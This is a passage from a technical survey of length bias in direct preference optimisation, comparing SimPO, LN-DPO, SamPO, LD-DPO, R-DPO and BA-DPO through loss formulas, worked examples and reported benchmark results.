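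Token counts clearly matter a lot here, though perhaps not for the reason given. When the chosen answers are short, each DPO update pushes down the probability of more tokens than it pushes up, and the gradient weight stays high while u is low. The model may have collapsed because the updates pushed too hard against long rejected answers, rather than too weakly towards short chosen ones. Lu and colleagues report benchmark accuracies for these runs but no win rates or answer lengths, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether the sum causes verbosity.

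### SimPO: average log-probabilities and no reference model

The best-known remedy is SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define by this loss:

−log σ( β · log π(chosen) / chosen length − β · log π(rejected) / rejected length − γ )

Unlike DPO, SimPO divides each log-probability by the answer's length, drops the reference model, and subtracts a target margin γ from the reward difference. Because of γ, a pair's gradient weight falls to 0.5 only once the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected one's by γ. Dividing by length was not new. Liu and colleagues describe two other methods, RRHF and PRO, that rank several answers by their average log-probability.

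Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability is closer to how the model generates text, because generation doesn't involve a reference model. They found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs where a DPO model gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward, it gave that answer the lower average log-probability. Averaging also removes the length effect in the reference model's ranking. If every token in pairs A and B has log-probability −1.1, all four answers average −1.1, and with γ = 1 both pairs start with a weight of 0.73.

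Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the Base versions, they trained the models first on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback. For the Instruct versions, they took existing chat models, sampled five answers per UltraFeedback prompt and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate, then the raw win rate, in per cent, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The last two columns each show SimPO with a different part removed, which they tested for the Mistral models.

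| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO, γ = 0 | SimPO, no averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, Base | 15.1 / 12.5 | 21.5 / 20.8 | 16.8 / 14.3 | 11.9 / 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 26.8 / 24.9 | 32.1 / 34.8 | 30.9 / 34.2 | 19.1 / 19.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 18.2 / 15.5 | 22.0 / 20.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.3 / 37.9 | 44.7 / 40.5 | – | – |

SimPO beats DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but the table has only one figure per setting and doesn't show how results vary across seeds.

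In SimPO's ablation, removing the averaging hurts performance most, and the model then writes long, repetitive text. SimPO without averaging differs from DPO because its reward is the plain sum of log-probabilities, with no reference model to compare against. In DPO, a long answer has a low probability under both the trained model and the reference model, so the ratio cancels much of the effect of length. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues measured a rank correlation between answer length and average log-probability of 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Averaging is therefore essential once the reference model is gone, but the ablation doesn't show how much it would improve DPO.

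Other results also suggest that averaging explains only part of SimPO's lead. Setting γ to zero removes 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point gain over DPO on the Mistral Base model, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points on the Instruct model. RRHF also averages, but it uses a different ranking loss and adds a term for imitating the best answer. Its LC win rate was lower than DPO's in all four settings.

SimPO also didn't make answers much shorter. By AlpacaEval's length measure, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers averaged 1,899 before preference training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. With Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, and a stronger reward model to rank the pairs, SimPO raised the LC win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and the raw win rate from 38.1% to 65.9%, while the average length grew from 1,571 to 1,833. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers are about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.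 That would also help explain why SimPO's lead is larger in raw than in LC win rate in three of the four settings. Meng and colleagues claim only that SimPO doesn't lengthen answers substantially. Later summaries go further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that dividing by length "naturally prevents length bias".

### LN-DPO: average log-ratios with the reference model

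Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) is a smaller change, and a better test of averaging because it keeps everything else:

−log σ( β · log [π(chosen) / ref(chosen)] / chosen length − β · log [π(rejected) / ref(rejected)] / rejected length )

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They argue that the reference model partly corrects for length, but the log-ratio still varies more for longer answers. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety, and tested it on prompts from HH. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers. The search over settings for DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO took about 86,000 GPU hours.

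At their best settings, the three methods produced answers of similar quality. DPO's answers beat the data set's chosen answers 77.1% of the time, and the rates for LN-DPO and SimPO were 0.8% and 3.1% higher in relative terms. In direct comparisons, no method won more than 51.2% against another. DPO's answers averaged 119.8 tokens, while LN-DPO's were 15.9% shorter and SimPO's 22.9% shorter. So averaging shortened the answers with no visible loss of quality, at least by this reward model's scores.

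SimPO's small lead may also be partly due to a larger hyperparameter search. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, but only five values of β for DPO and six for LN-DPO, and the best of 24 attempts will tend to look better than the best of five. They were more interested in performance away from the optimum, since few users have the resources for such a search. DPO did worse there, winning only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO at the 75th percentile of each method's runs. But the reduction in length was also smaller, and among the best quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO did.

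The study doesn't report a length-controlled win rate or the spread across seeds. It also capped answers at 256 tokens, so it couldn't have detected the runaway growth in length that repeated rounds of DPO can produce.

LN-DPO and SimPO also treat hard pairs differently, if a pair counts as hard when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one. Ahrabian and colleagues show that LN-DPO is essentially SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, which depends on how strongly the reference model already prefers the chosen answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer an average log-probability of −1.3 and the rejected one −1.1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO initially gives this pair a weight of 0.80, or 0.65 if the two averages are swapped. LN-DPO initially gives a weight of 0.5 in both cases. SimPO thus emphasises pairs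 that the reference model ranks wrongly more heavily early in training. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO may therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels, but they did not test this.

### SamPO: the same number of tokens from each answer

SamPO keeps the sum but makes both answers contribute equally many terms. If m is the length of the shorter answer, the method draws m tokens at random from the longer one and computes

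u = β · Σ log-ratios of m chosen tokens − β · Σ log-ratios of m rejected tokens

For pair A, m is 150, so with a log-ratio of 0.05 on every token, both sums are 7.5 and u is zero. Averaged over many draws, u is β · m times the difference between the two answers' mean log-ratios. SamPO is therefore close to LN-DPO with a β that grows with the shorter answer's length, plus sampling noise. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and multiplying the result by the mean of the two lengths to restore the usual scale. They prefer sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens.

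They compared the methods on UltraFeedback with GPT-4 as the judge. Each table cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate, LC win rate and mean length in tokens. They call the table's R-DPO "length-normed DPO", which is confusing because the method doesn't divide by length.

| Method | Tulu-2-13B-SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 5.1% / 10.0% / 262 | 22.6% / 22.9% / 421 |
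| DPO | 10.7% / 15.0% / 372 | 23.3% / 23.2% / 422 |
| R-DPO | 7.5% / 13.4% / 250 | 24.0% / 27.4% / 377 |
| SimPO | 5.2% / 7.8% / 336 | 26.8% / 31.3% / 375 |
| Averaged log-ratios | 9.2% / 14.5% / 283 | – |
| SamPO | 11.8% / 17.6% / 339 | 29.0% / 32.0% / 375 |

SamPO has the highest win rates in both columns, but on Tulu it only partly solves the length problem. DPO added 110 tokens to the starting model's answers, and SamPO added 77. Averaging added 21, with an LC win rate close to DPO's. The three-point gap between SamPO and averaging is weak evidence for sampling, because the table shows no spread over seeds and the two versions also scale the margin differently. For pair A, averaging multiplies the difference by 225 and SamPO multiplies it by 150, which amounts to using different values of β.

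SimPO nearly matches SamPO on Llama-3, but on Tulu its LC win rate is below that of the starting model. Lu and colleagues also evaluated the Llama-3 SimPO model that Meng and colleagues had released. It reached an LC win rate of 43.4%, compared with 31.3% for the version Lu and colleagues trained. They attribute part of the gap to the better preference data used to train the released model. However, the released model did worse on their other benchmarks.

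The token correction could even change answer lengths in the wrong direction on older data. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR, and had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each trained model with the SFT model's.

| Method | HH: raw win rate / tokens | TL;DR: raw win rate / tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 74.5% / 250 | 61.0% / 54 |
| SimPO | 78.9% / 15 | 33.3% / 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% / 113 | 65.7% / 70 |

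SamPO's HH answers were less than half as long as DPO's, but its TL;DR summaries were longer. SimPO shortened its outputs too much. In one HH example, the preferred answer offered to send some links, while SimPO's whole reply was "Sure!" Some of its summaries were also ungrammatical. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, but it still rated SimPO's very short HH answers above the SFT model's in 79% of cases, so it doesn't always penalise missing content. Lu and colleagues report no LC win rates for these two data sets.

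A larger test used human judges. It started from a model based on Qwen1.5-72B and used about 480,000 preference pairs for training. Annotators marked answers as acceptable or incorrect in reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role play. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. This result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on a judge model, but without answer lengths it's hard to tell whether the gain had anything to do with verbosity.

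### LD-DPO: a discount on the extra tokens

LD-DPO, the method proposed in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, leaves the shorter answer untouched and discounts the end of the longer one. With m again the shorter length, it replaces an answer's probability by

(product of the first m token probabilities) · (product of the remaining token probabilities)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at α = 0 the tokens after position m don't count at all. Discounting both the trained and the reference model's probabilities in this way reduces u in pair A from 0.75 to 0.75α, or 0.375 at α = 0.5.

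The paper's theoretical argument for the method is weak. It relies on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, where the less probable answer, usually the longer one, has the larger derivative. But training changes the model's parameters, and a change in the parameters moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount. The two factors cancel exactly, leaving the DPO gradient from earlier, with the same coefficient for both answers. Length still affects this gradient through the number of tokens in each answer and through u, which is enough reason to try a discount.

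The experiments covered three model families, each in a Base and an Instruct or Chat version, all trained on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The cells below give the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate and the mean length in tokens.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B, Base | 6.6% / 220 | 6.7% / 266 | 7.3% / 246 | 8.8% / 259 | 10.4% / 208 |
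| Llama-2-13B, Chat | 23.5% / 452 | 25.5% / 487 | 26.4% / 471 | 26.1% / 484 | 28.2% / 449 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 8.4% / 167 | 12.6% / 235 | 10.0% / 194 | 14.6% / 200 | 16.8% / 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 38.3% / 326 | 40.2% / 393 | 39.1% / 374 | 40.8% / 368 | 44.0% / 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, Base | 7.6% / 173 | 10.2% / 204 | 12.1% / 181 | 10.9% / 187 | 12.1% / 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, Instruct | 34.1% / 373 | 35.6% / 437 | 35.1% / 430 | 37.1% / 399 | 40.9% / 356 |

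According to the abstract, LD-DPO's answers are 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's, while the figures in this table give a range of 8 to 39%. LD-DPO also has the highest LC win rate in every row, though by a negligible margin on the Qwen2 Base model. Its answers are always shorter than those of the model before preference training, so it more than cancels DPO's lengthening.

The comparison favours LD-DPO, however, because the experimenters tried ten values of α and chose the one with the best results for each model, but list only one setting each for SimPO and R-DPO. SimPO falls behind DPO in three of the six rows, although it beat DPO in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested. Either SimPO's advantage depends heavily on tuning or it doesn't carry over well to other models.

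The paper reports raw win rates for Arena-Hard but not AlpacaEval, and only for the Instruct and Chat models. LD-DPO and DPO had nearly equal win rates on Llama-2 (10.1% and 10.2%) and Llama-3 (28.0% and 27.6%), with LD-DPO's answers 9% and 13% shorter, respectively. On Qwen2, LD-DPO's win rate was 31.2% and DPO's was 23.4%. This paper doesn't report variation across seeds either, but similar win rates with shorter answers are evidence in LD-DPO's favour, as they were for R-DPO.

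An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct applied the discount to only one side of each pair. Discounting only the chosen answers cut the mean length from DPO's 393 tokens to 352, and discounting only the rejected ones cut it to 351. Discounting both cut it to 308, so the two effects are roughly additive. The drop from discounting only the rejected answers is surprising, since the discount weakens the push against the end of a long rejected answer. The paper suggests that training then concentrates more on the short chosen answer.

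Very small values of α made the results worse. The best values were 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The paper concludes that stronger models are less sensitive to length and learn more from the extra tokens. Three models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for a trend, but it makes sense that ignoring the extra tokens altogether would hurt, because the conclusion of a long answer often comes at the end.

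### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging stops a model from lowering its loss by raising all log-ratios uniformly, but it doesn't change the labels. If annotators favour answers with a closing summary, the summary's tokens will get higher log-ratios and raise the average. A model can also still fit pair A's label by making stopping less likely at the point where the short answer ends and the long one continues. The two annotators from earlier preferred pair A's long answer for different reasons, but their labels still give the same LN-DPO loss.

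In the LD-DPO experiments, SimPO left between 26 and 89% of the length that DPO added, depending on the model, and SamPO left between 41 and 91%. These methods differ from DPO in more than the token count, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the sum. But if the sum were the whole cause, SamPO, which stays closest to DPO, should have removed nearly all of the extra length. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write that SimPO's normalisation "addresses verbosity bias", but they also ask why all methods suffer from length hacking. Both can be true if the normalisation removes the amplification and leaves the underlying preference.

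Averaging also introduces distortions. Suppose one decisive token, such as the correct final digit of a calculation, has a log-ratio of 3. In DPO with β = 0.1, it adds 0.3 to the reward of any answer that contains it. In LN-DPO with β = 2, it adds 0.04 to the reward of a 150-token answer but only 0.02 to that of a 300-token one. Because an average measures quality per token, an answer with two good arguments in 300 tokens scores no higher than one with a single good argument in 150. SamPO has a similar problem, since in pair A it leaves out any given token of the chosen answer half the time.

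LN-DPO and SimPO also change the updates, because each token's share of the gradient is inversely proportional to the length of its answer. In pair B, each token of the short chosen answer gets twice as strong a push as each token of the long rejected one. This favours the wording of short chosen answers and may have contributed to SimPO's 15-token replies on HH. Lu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and SimPO's lack of a reference model could also be responsible.

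SimPO alone has a further weakness. Its reward is based on the average log-probability itself, so padding an answer with predictable text can raise the reward. If a 100-token answer has an average of −1.1, adding 50 tokens of stock phrases that the model predicts easily, at −0.2 each, raises the average to −0.8. With β = 2, the reward rises by 0.6. In LN-DPO, most of this gain would cancel because the reference model would also predict those phrases easily.

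More recent evidence doesn't clearly favour averaging. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods by their average scores over eight kinds of task, including maths, coding and writing. On SmolLM-3B, DPO scored 4.70 and SimPO 4.59, both below the starting model's 4.84. On Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO scored 6.62 and DPO 6.45, both above the starting model's 6.33. These differences are too small and inconsistent to settle much, and the table of scores doesn't include answer lengths.

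Some developers of open models still use the original DPO loss. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives this loss with summed log-ratios and no correction for length. It credits DPO with better instruction-following in English and Arabic and a higher win rate on the Vicuna questions, an early chat benchmark. It also lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the open-weight models trained with DPO, but doesn't specify whether their developers normalised for length.

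## Estimating how much annotators favour long answers

In R-DPO, the experimenter has to guess the bonus that annotators give to long answers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate it from the votes. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, fits a parameter for how strongly annotators favour a declared attribute jointly with the language model. The attribute can be anything a program can detect in an answer, such as a signature, Markdown formatting or length. The method builds on *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues, 2024), which added a bias parameter for each evaluator to the Bradley-Terry model.

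### A learned bias inside the loss

In the length experiments, an answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in its pair. BA-DPO assumes that annotator k adds a bonus θ_k to the reward of a long answer and then votes according to the Bradley-Terry model. The bonus doesn't involve the rescaling constant Z, so Z cancels as it does in DPO. The loss for one vote is

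−log σ(u + b)

where b is θ_k if the chosen answer is the long one, −θ_k if the rejected answer is the long one, and 0 if the two are closer in length. With every θ_k at zero, this is the DPO loss. The gradient for the language model is

−β · σ(−u − b) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

so only the weight differs from DPO's. Take θ = 0.8 and u = 0.5 for both example pairs. In pair A the bias favours the chosen answer, b is 0.8, and the weight is σ(−1.3) = 0.214. In pair B the annotator chose the short answer despite the bias, b is −0.8, and the weight is σ(0.3) = 0.574. Plain DPO gives both pairs 0.378.

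Training also adjusts θ. Each vote for a long answer raises it and each vote for a short one lowers it, in proportion to the pair's weight. In the example, these effects balance when 73% of the pairs are like A, since 0.73 × 0.214 equals 0.27 × 0.574. Long answers win the same share of votes in MultiPref, the data set that Ferrara and colleagues used. If u were zero on every pair, θ would settle at the log-odds of that share, 0.99. In the example, θ is only 0.8 because the model has learned a margin of 0.5 on every training pair, whichever answer was longer. A learned θ below 0.99 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that some long answers won on quality.

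### A yes-or-no bonus instead of a charge per token

R-DPO also adds a length term inside σ, and on pairs A and B the two methods nearly agree. With α = 0.005, a difference of 150 tokens shifts the margin by 0.75, against 0.8 for BA-DPO. They differ on pairs with other lengths (assuming that word counts rise in proportion to token counts):

| Tokens in chosen / rejected answer | R-DPO's shift, α = 0.005 | BA-DPO's shift, θ = 0.8 |
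| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 / 15 | 0.075 | 0.8 |
| 300 / 150 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 900 / 700 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 900 / 300 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The votes in MultiPref give some support to the yes-or-no version. Ferrara and colleagues computed the log-odds of a win for the longer answer at four thresholds. It was 0.91 among pairs with a length ratio of at least 1.25, 0.99 at 1.5 or more, 1.04 at 2 or more, and 1.05 at 3 or more. If annotators gave a fixed bonus for every token, one would expect the figure to keep climbing, unless the longest answers were also worse in other ways. A threshold of 1 would make length play a role in almost every pair, because one answer is longer than the other in 99.5% of comparisons.

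BA-DPO's formula also allows attributes that vary continuously. If the attribute is the token count and all annotators share one θ, BA-DPO becomes R-DPO with a learned α. Ferrara and colleagues don't test that version, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of learning the correction from the benefit of using a yes-or-no attribute.

### What the votes can and can't reveal

We can't tell from one annotator's labels how much of their preference for long answers comes from the answers' quality and how much from a bias towards length. Ferrara and colleagues prove exactly how much of this ambiguity remains when many annotators vote.

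Suppose two annotators, X and Y, judge many pairs like A. X votes for the long answer 73% of the time (a log-odds of 1), and Y votes for it 88% of the time (a log-odds of 2). Each row below predicts these rates exactly.

| Reward for the long answer | X's bias | Y's bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Y's bias exceeds X's by 1 in every row, so we can tell from the votes how the two annotators differ. We can't tell whether long answers deserve a reward of 1 and X is unbiased, or whether they deserve nothing and both annotators are biased. In general, adding any amount c to the reward of every long answer and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so more votes of the same kind don't resolve the ambiguity. By the theorem, this is the only ambiguity left, apart from changes in reward that DPO can't detect either.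 The theorem requires that a chain of shared pairs with clearly different lengths links all the annotators, which is normally true if annotators receive pairs at random.

The differences between annotators don't help correct the model's answers. The model's input doesn't identify the annotator, so the model can't write longer answers for Y than for X. Its answers depend on the level of bias that all annotators share, which the votes don't determine. At the optimum, moving c from the biases into the reward multiplies the model's odds of giving a long answer rather than an equivalent short one by exp(c/β), which is about 3,000 when c = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

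### Why keeping the reference model's length is a choice

The loss is equally low whether θ or the model learns the shared preference for long answers, so in practice the training procedure determines how much of it each one learns. The model starts out equal to its reference, with θ at zero. θ then moves much faster because it has its own optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the weights of the smaller model in the experiments. θ therefore learns most of the preference before the model can, and the model stays closer to the reference model's length.

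Two of the paper's control experiments support this account. In one, 60 simulated annotators with known biases towards gender-coded and race-coded names voted on UltraFeedback answers signed with invented names. When Ferrara and colleagues quadrupled the language model's learning rate, the share of DPO's bias that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race, although the learned gender bias hardly changed. The other control gave each MultiPref annotator a separate θ with no common part, so each θ learned only from that annotator's votes, and the average reached just 0.42. These separate θs removed 17% of DPO's lengthening, while a single θ for everyone removed 51%. Assigning the votes to annotators at random gave 16%, so knowing who voted made almost no difference.

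That last result makes the method easier to use, because BA-DPO with a single θ doesn't need annotator identities, and few data sets record who cast each vote. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives the example of HelpSteer2, which contains only combined scores and no annotator identities.

Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of level normative and show that one can choose a different level. For the signed answers, they started from a DPO model that favoured woman-coded names 96% of the time and trained it towards targets of 30%, 50% and 70%. In one run per target, the model reached 26%, 53% and 68%. They keep the reference model as the standard for length because a fair length is harder to state than a fair rate for names.

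That standard isn't neutral, because they fine-tuned each reference model on the answers that most annotators chose, and long answers win most of the votes in MultiPref. The reference model has probably already learned some of the annotators' preference for long answers, and BA-DPO doesn't remove that part. They avoided this problem for the signed answers by assigning the names at random before fine-tuning, but they took no comparable step for length.

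### The comparison on MultiPref

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts, from a pool of 227 annotators, voted on each comparison. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts annotators as divided on about 39% of the pairs, even after excluding those on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. Ferrara and colleagues dropped the ties, which left 30,847 votes, and held out about a tenth of these for testing.

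They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in full and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices. They ran each method with three seeds and β = 0.1. They sampled answers to 300 held-out prompts and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. They report mean answer lengths but neither raw nor LC win rates.

They also report a held-out gap, which measures whether the model has learned the annotators' preference for long answers. The model predicts a held-out vote correctly if the implicit margin is positive, meaning that its implicit reward is higher for the answer the annotator chose. The gap is the accuracy on pairs with a long answer minus the accuracy on pairs whose answers are similar in length. A model that favours long answers will predict biased votes better when one answer is long, so its gap is positive.

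Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens, the held-out gap in percentage points and the judge's score, all averaged over seeds. Judge scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 289 / – / −1.34 | 310 / – / 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 / 12.6 / −0.66 | 378 / 9.5 / 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all | 341 / 1.9 / −0.66 | 344 / 3.4 / 6.10 |
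| BA-DPO, shared θ plus individual deviations | 335 / 0.1 / −0.78 | 347 / 4.6 / 6.10 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 / −4.0 / −0.74 | 317 / −3.8 / 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 / 8.8 / −0.76 | 383 / 6.1 / 6.70 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added and most of the gap on the smaller model. The learned θ was around 0.8 for the 0.5B model and 0.7 for the 8B model. A check on Mistral-7B, also with three seeds, gave similar results. DPO raised the mean length from 313 to 395 tokens, and BA-DPO with one θ brought it down to 355. However, the share of the added length that BA-DPO removed varied widely between seeds, and this check didn't include R-DPO or SamPO.

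SamPO, which samples equally many tokens from both answers, made the smaller model's answers longer than DPO did. Lu and colleagues had found the opposite on UltraFeedback, but the same on TL;DR. One possible reason is that DPO's sum gives pairs like A less weight when log-ratios are positive, which happens to limit answer length, and SamPO removes this effect. In MultiPref, most of the pairs with a large difference in length are like A. Nobody has tested this explanation.

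### Does a negative gap mean a reversed bias?

Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that the penalty reversed the bias, and the accuracies behind the gap support this interpretation. In a preliminary run with the 0.5B model, R-DPO agreed with 51.7% of the votes on pairs of similar length but only 46.9% on pairs with a long answer. A model with no length preference should agree with at least half of the votes in either group, unless it judges quality worse than chance. Annotators mostly chose the long answer in the second group, so a figure below 50% there suggests that the model favours short ones.

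The reversal is small, though. With only about 3,000 held-out votes, sampling error alone is roughly ±3.6 points, and somewhat more because several votes concern the same pair. The paper's intervals cover variation between seeds but not this error, because every run uses the same votes. R-DPO's gap of about −4 is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, although the evidence that it differs from DPO's gap is much stronger. On the 8B model, BA-DPO's gaps of 3.4 and 4.6 are about as far from zero as R-DPO's −3.8.

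The right target for the gap depends on how length relates to quality in the data, so it isn't exactly zero either. If long answers are often better, an unbiased model should predict votes for them more accurately and have a positive gap. If quality and length are unrelated, the annotators' bias makes their votes harder to predict from quality, and an unbiased model should have a slightly negative gap.

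A gap near zero is also weak evidence that the model has learned to recognise quality. In the preliminary runs, the 0.5B model trained with DPO agreed with 64.0% of votes on pairs with a long answer and 52.1% on the rest. With BA-DPO and one θ, the figures were 52.6% and 51.6%. BA-DPO removed the model's advantage on pairs with a long answer, but left its predictions close to chance on both kinds of pair. Disagreement between annotators limits any model's accuracy, but probably not to 52%.

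The gap can also miss lengthening in a model's own answers. R-DPO's models favour short answers on the held-out pairs but still write slightly longer answers than the reference model. BA-DPO nearly closes the gap on the 0.5B model but still adds about 50 tokens. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that implicit reward can be unrelated to length on the preference data and still rise with length on a model's own answers. The added tokens may be useful, but neither the gap nor the token count can show whether they are.

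### How far the comparison supports BA-DPO

The judge's scores don't settle how BA-DPO affects answer quality. On the 8B model, they rise with answer length across all the methods, from 4.85 for the reference model to 6.70 for SamPO. BA-DPO scores about 0.4 below DPO, which could reflect a loss of quality or only the judge's bias towards length. According to the abstract, there is no loss in judged quality, but the conclusion limits this claim to cases where the judge can be read independently of the attribute, which excludes length. On the 0.5B model, the trained models' scores are too close together, given the variation between seeds, to rank the methods. The experiment shows that BA-DPO shortens answers, but a single judge with no length-controlled win rate or human evaluation isn't enough to establish that it improves them.

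Ferrara and colleagues stopped generation at 512 tokens. With mean lengths of 385 and 421 on the smaller model, DPO and SamPO probably reached this cap often, so the table may understate how much they lengthen answers.

The choice of α matters more for the comparison with R-DPO. Ferrara and colleagues chose the settings for the baselines they compared with their own method, and they replaced what they call R-DPO's published strength of 0.02 with 0.005. They had good reason to, because in a single run with the 0.5B model, α = 0.02 cut the answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length, and the judge scored them below the reference model's. The model agreed with only 28.7% of the votes on pairs with a long answer, about what it would get by almost always favouring the short one. However, 0.005 was also a published value, which Park and colleagues used on HH's much shorter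 answers.

There is no evidence that α = 0.005 is the best value for MultiPref. Plain DPO is R-DPO with α = 0, so the table gives two points on the curve for each model. Linear interpolation between them gives a zero gap at α ≈ 0.0038 for the 0.5B model and 0.0036 for the 8B model, with mean lengths of about 329 and 335 tokens. BA-DPO's answers average 335 to 347 tokens. The real curve may not be straight, but a slightly weaker penalty could plausibly match BA-DPO on both measures. If so, BA-DPO's main advantage is that it finds a reasonable strength in one training run, whereas R-DPO needs a search over α.

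## What models exploit once length is corrected

A length correction changes how much credit a model gets for longer answers, but not the labels. Suppose the long answer in pair A also has headings and a confident tone. If a penalty cancels the credit for its extra tokens, the model can still lower its loss by using more headings or sounding more confident. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where correcting for one feature leads the model to exploit another. An experiment has to show that the correction makes the second feature grow. If the feature was already there and stays the same, the correction has only failed to address it.

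### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Developers can make preference pairs cheaply, without a judge, by having a large and a small model from the same family answer each prompt and treating the large model's answer as chosen. According to the delta learning hypothesis, this works as long as the chosen answers are clearly better than the rejected ones, even if they are no better than what the model being trained could write itself. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, looked for hidden shortcuts in such data. They note that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 also used pairs of this kind and found that they complement judge-labelled ones.

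Every chosen answer in such a data set comes from one model and every rejected answer from another, so any habit that differs between the two models helps predict the label. Take a rule that looks only for bold text and guesses at random when both answers or neither have it. The rule picks the chosen answer with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · |large model's rate of bold text − small model's rate|

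Suppose the large model's answer is always the preferred one, and the large model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%. A rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 75% of the time even though it ignores their content. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this. Comparing overall rates of bold text can also miss the problem. If the large model uses bold text in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its coding answers, and the small model does the reverse, the overall rates are identical when there are equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. But a model that can tell maths from coding can still predict 90% of the labels.

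Mixing answers from many generators weakens such shortcuts, because a given pattern appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one. A shortcut remains if better models generally share the pattern, or if the judge gives higher scores to answers that contain it.

Curci and colleagues started with a preference data set made for OLMo 2 1B, in which several models wrote the answers and a judge labelled them. They kept the prompts, generated new answers with five pairs of strong and weak models, and trained several models on each version of the data set using the length-normalised DPO loss. The table gives the length gap in each data set, in characters, and the change in average benchmark score after training. The fourth column is the mean change for Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral-7B on seven benchmarks. The last column is the change for OLMo 2 1B on four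 benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer | Median difference | Four models | OLMo 2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several models and a judge | 55.3% | 64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87.0% | 723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | 47.7% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B / 1B | 43.8% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

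Strong-weak pairs did much worse than the original data everywhere. The length gap explains little of this, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length gap and still gave the four models less than half the gain from the original data. On OLMo 2 1B they did worst of all, perhaps because the rejected answers came from a later version of the same model, so training lowered the probability of text much like the model's own.

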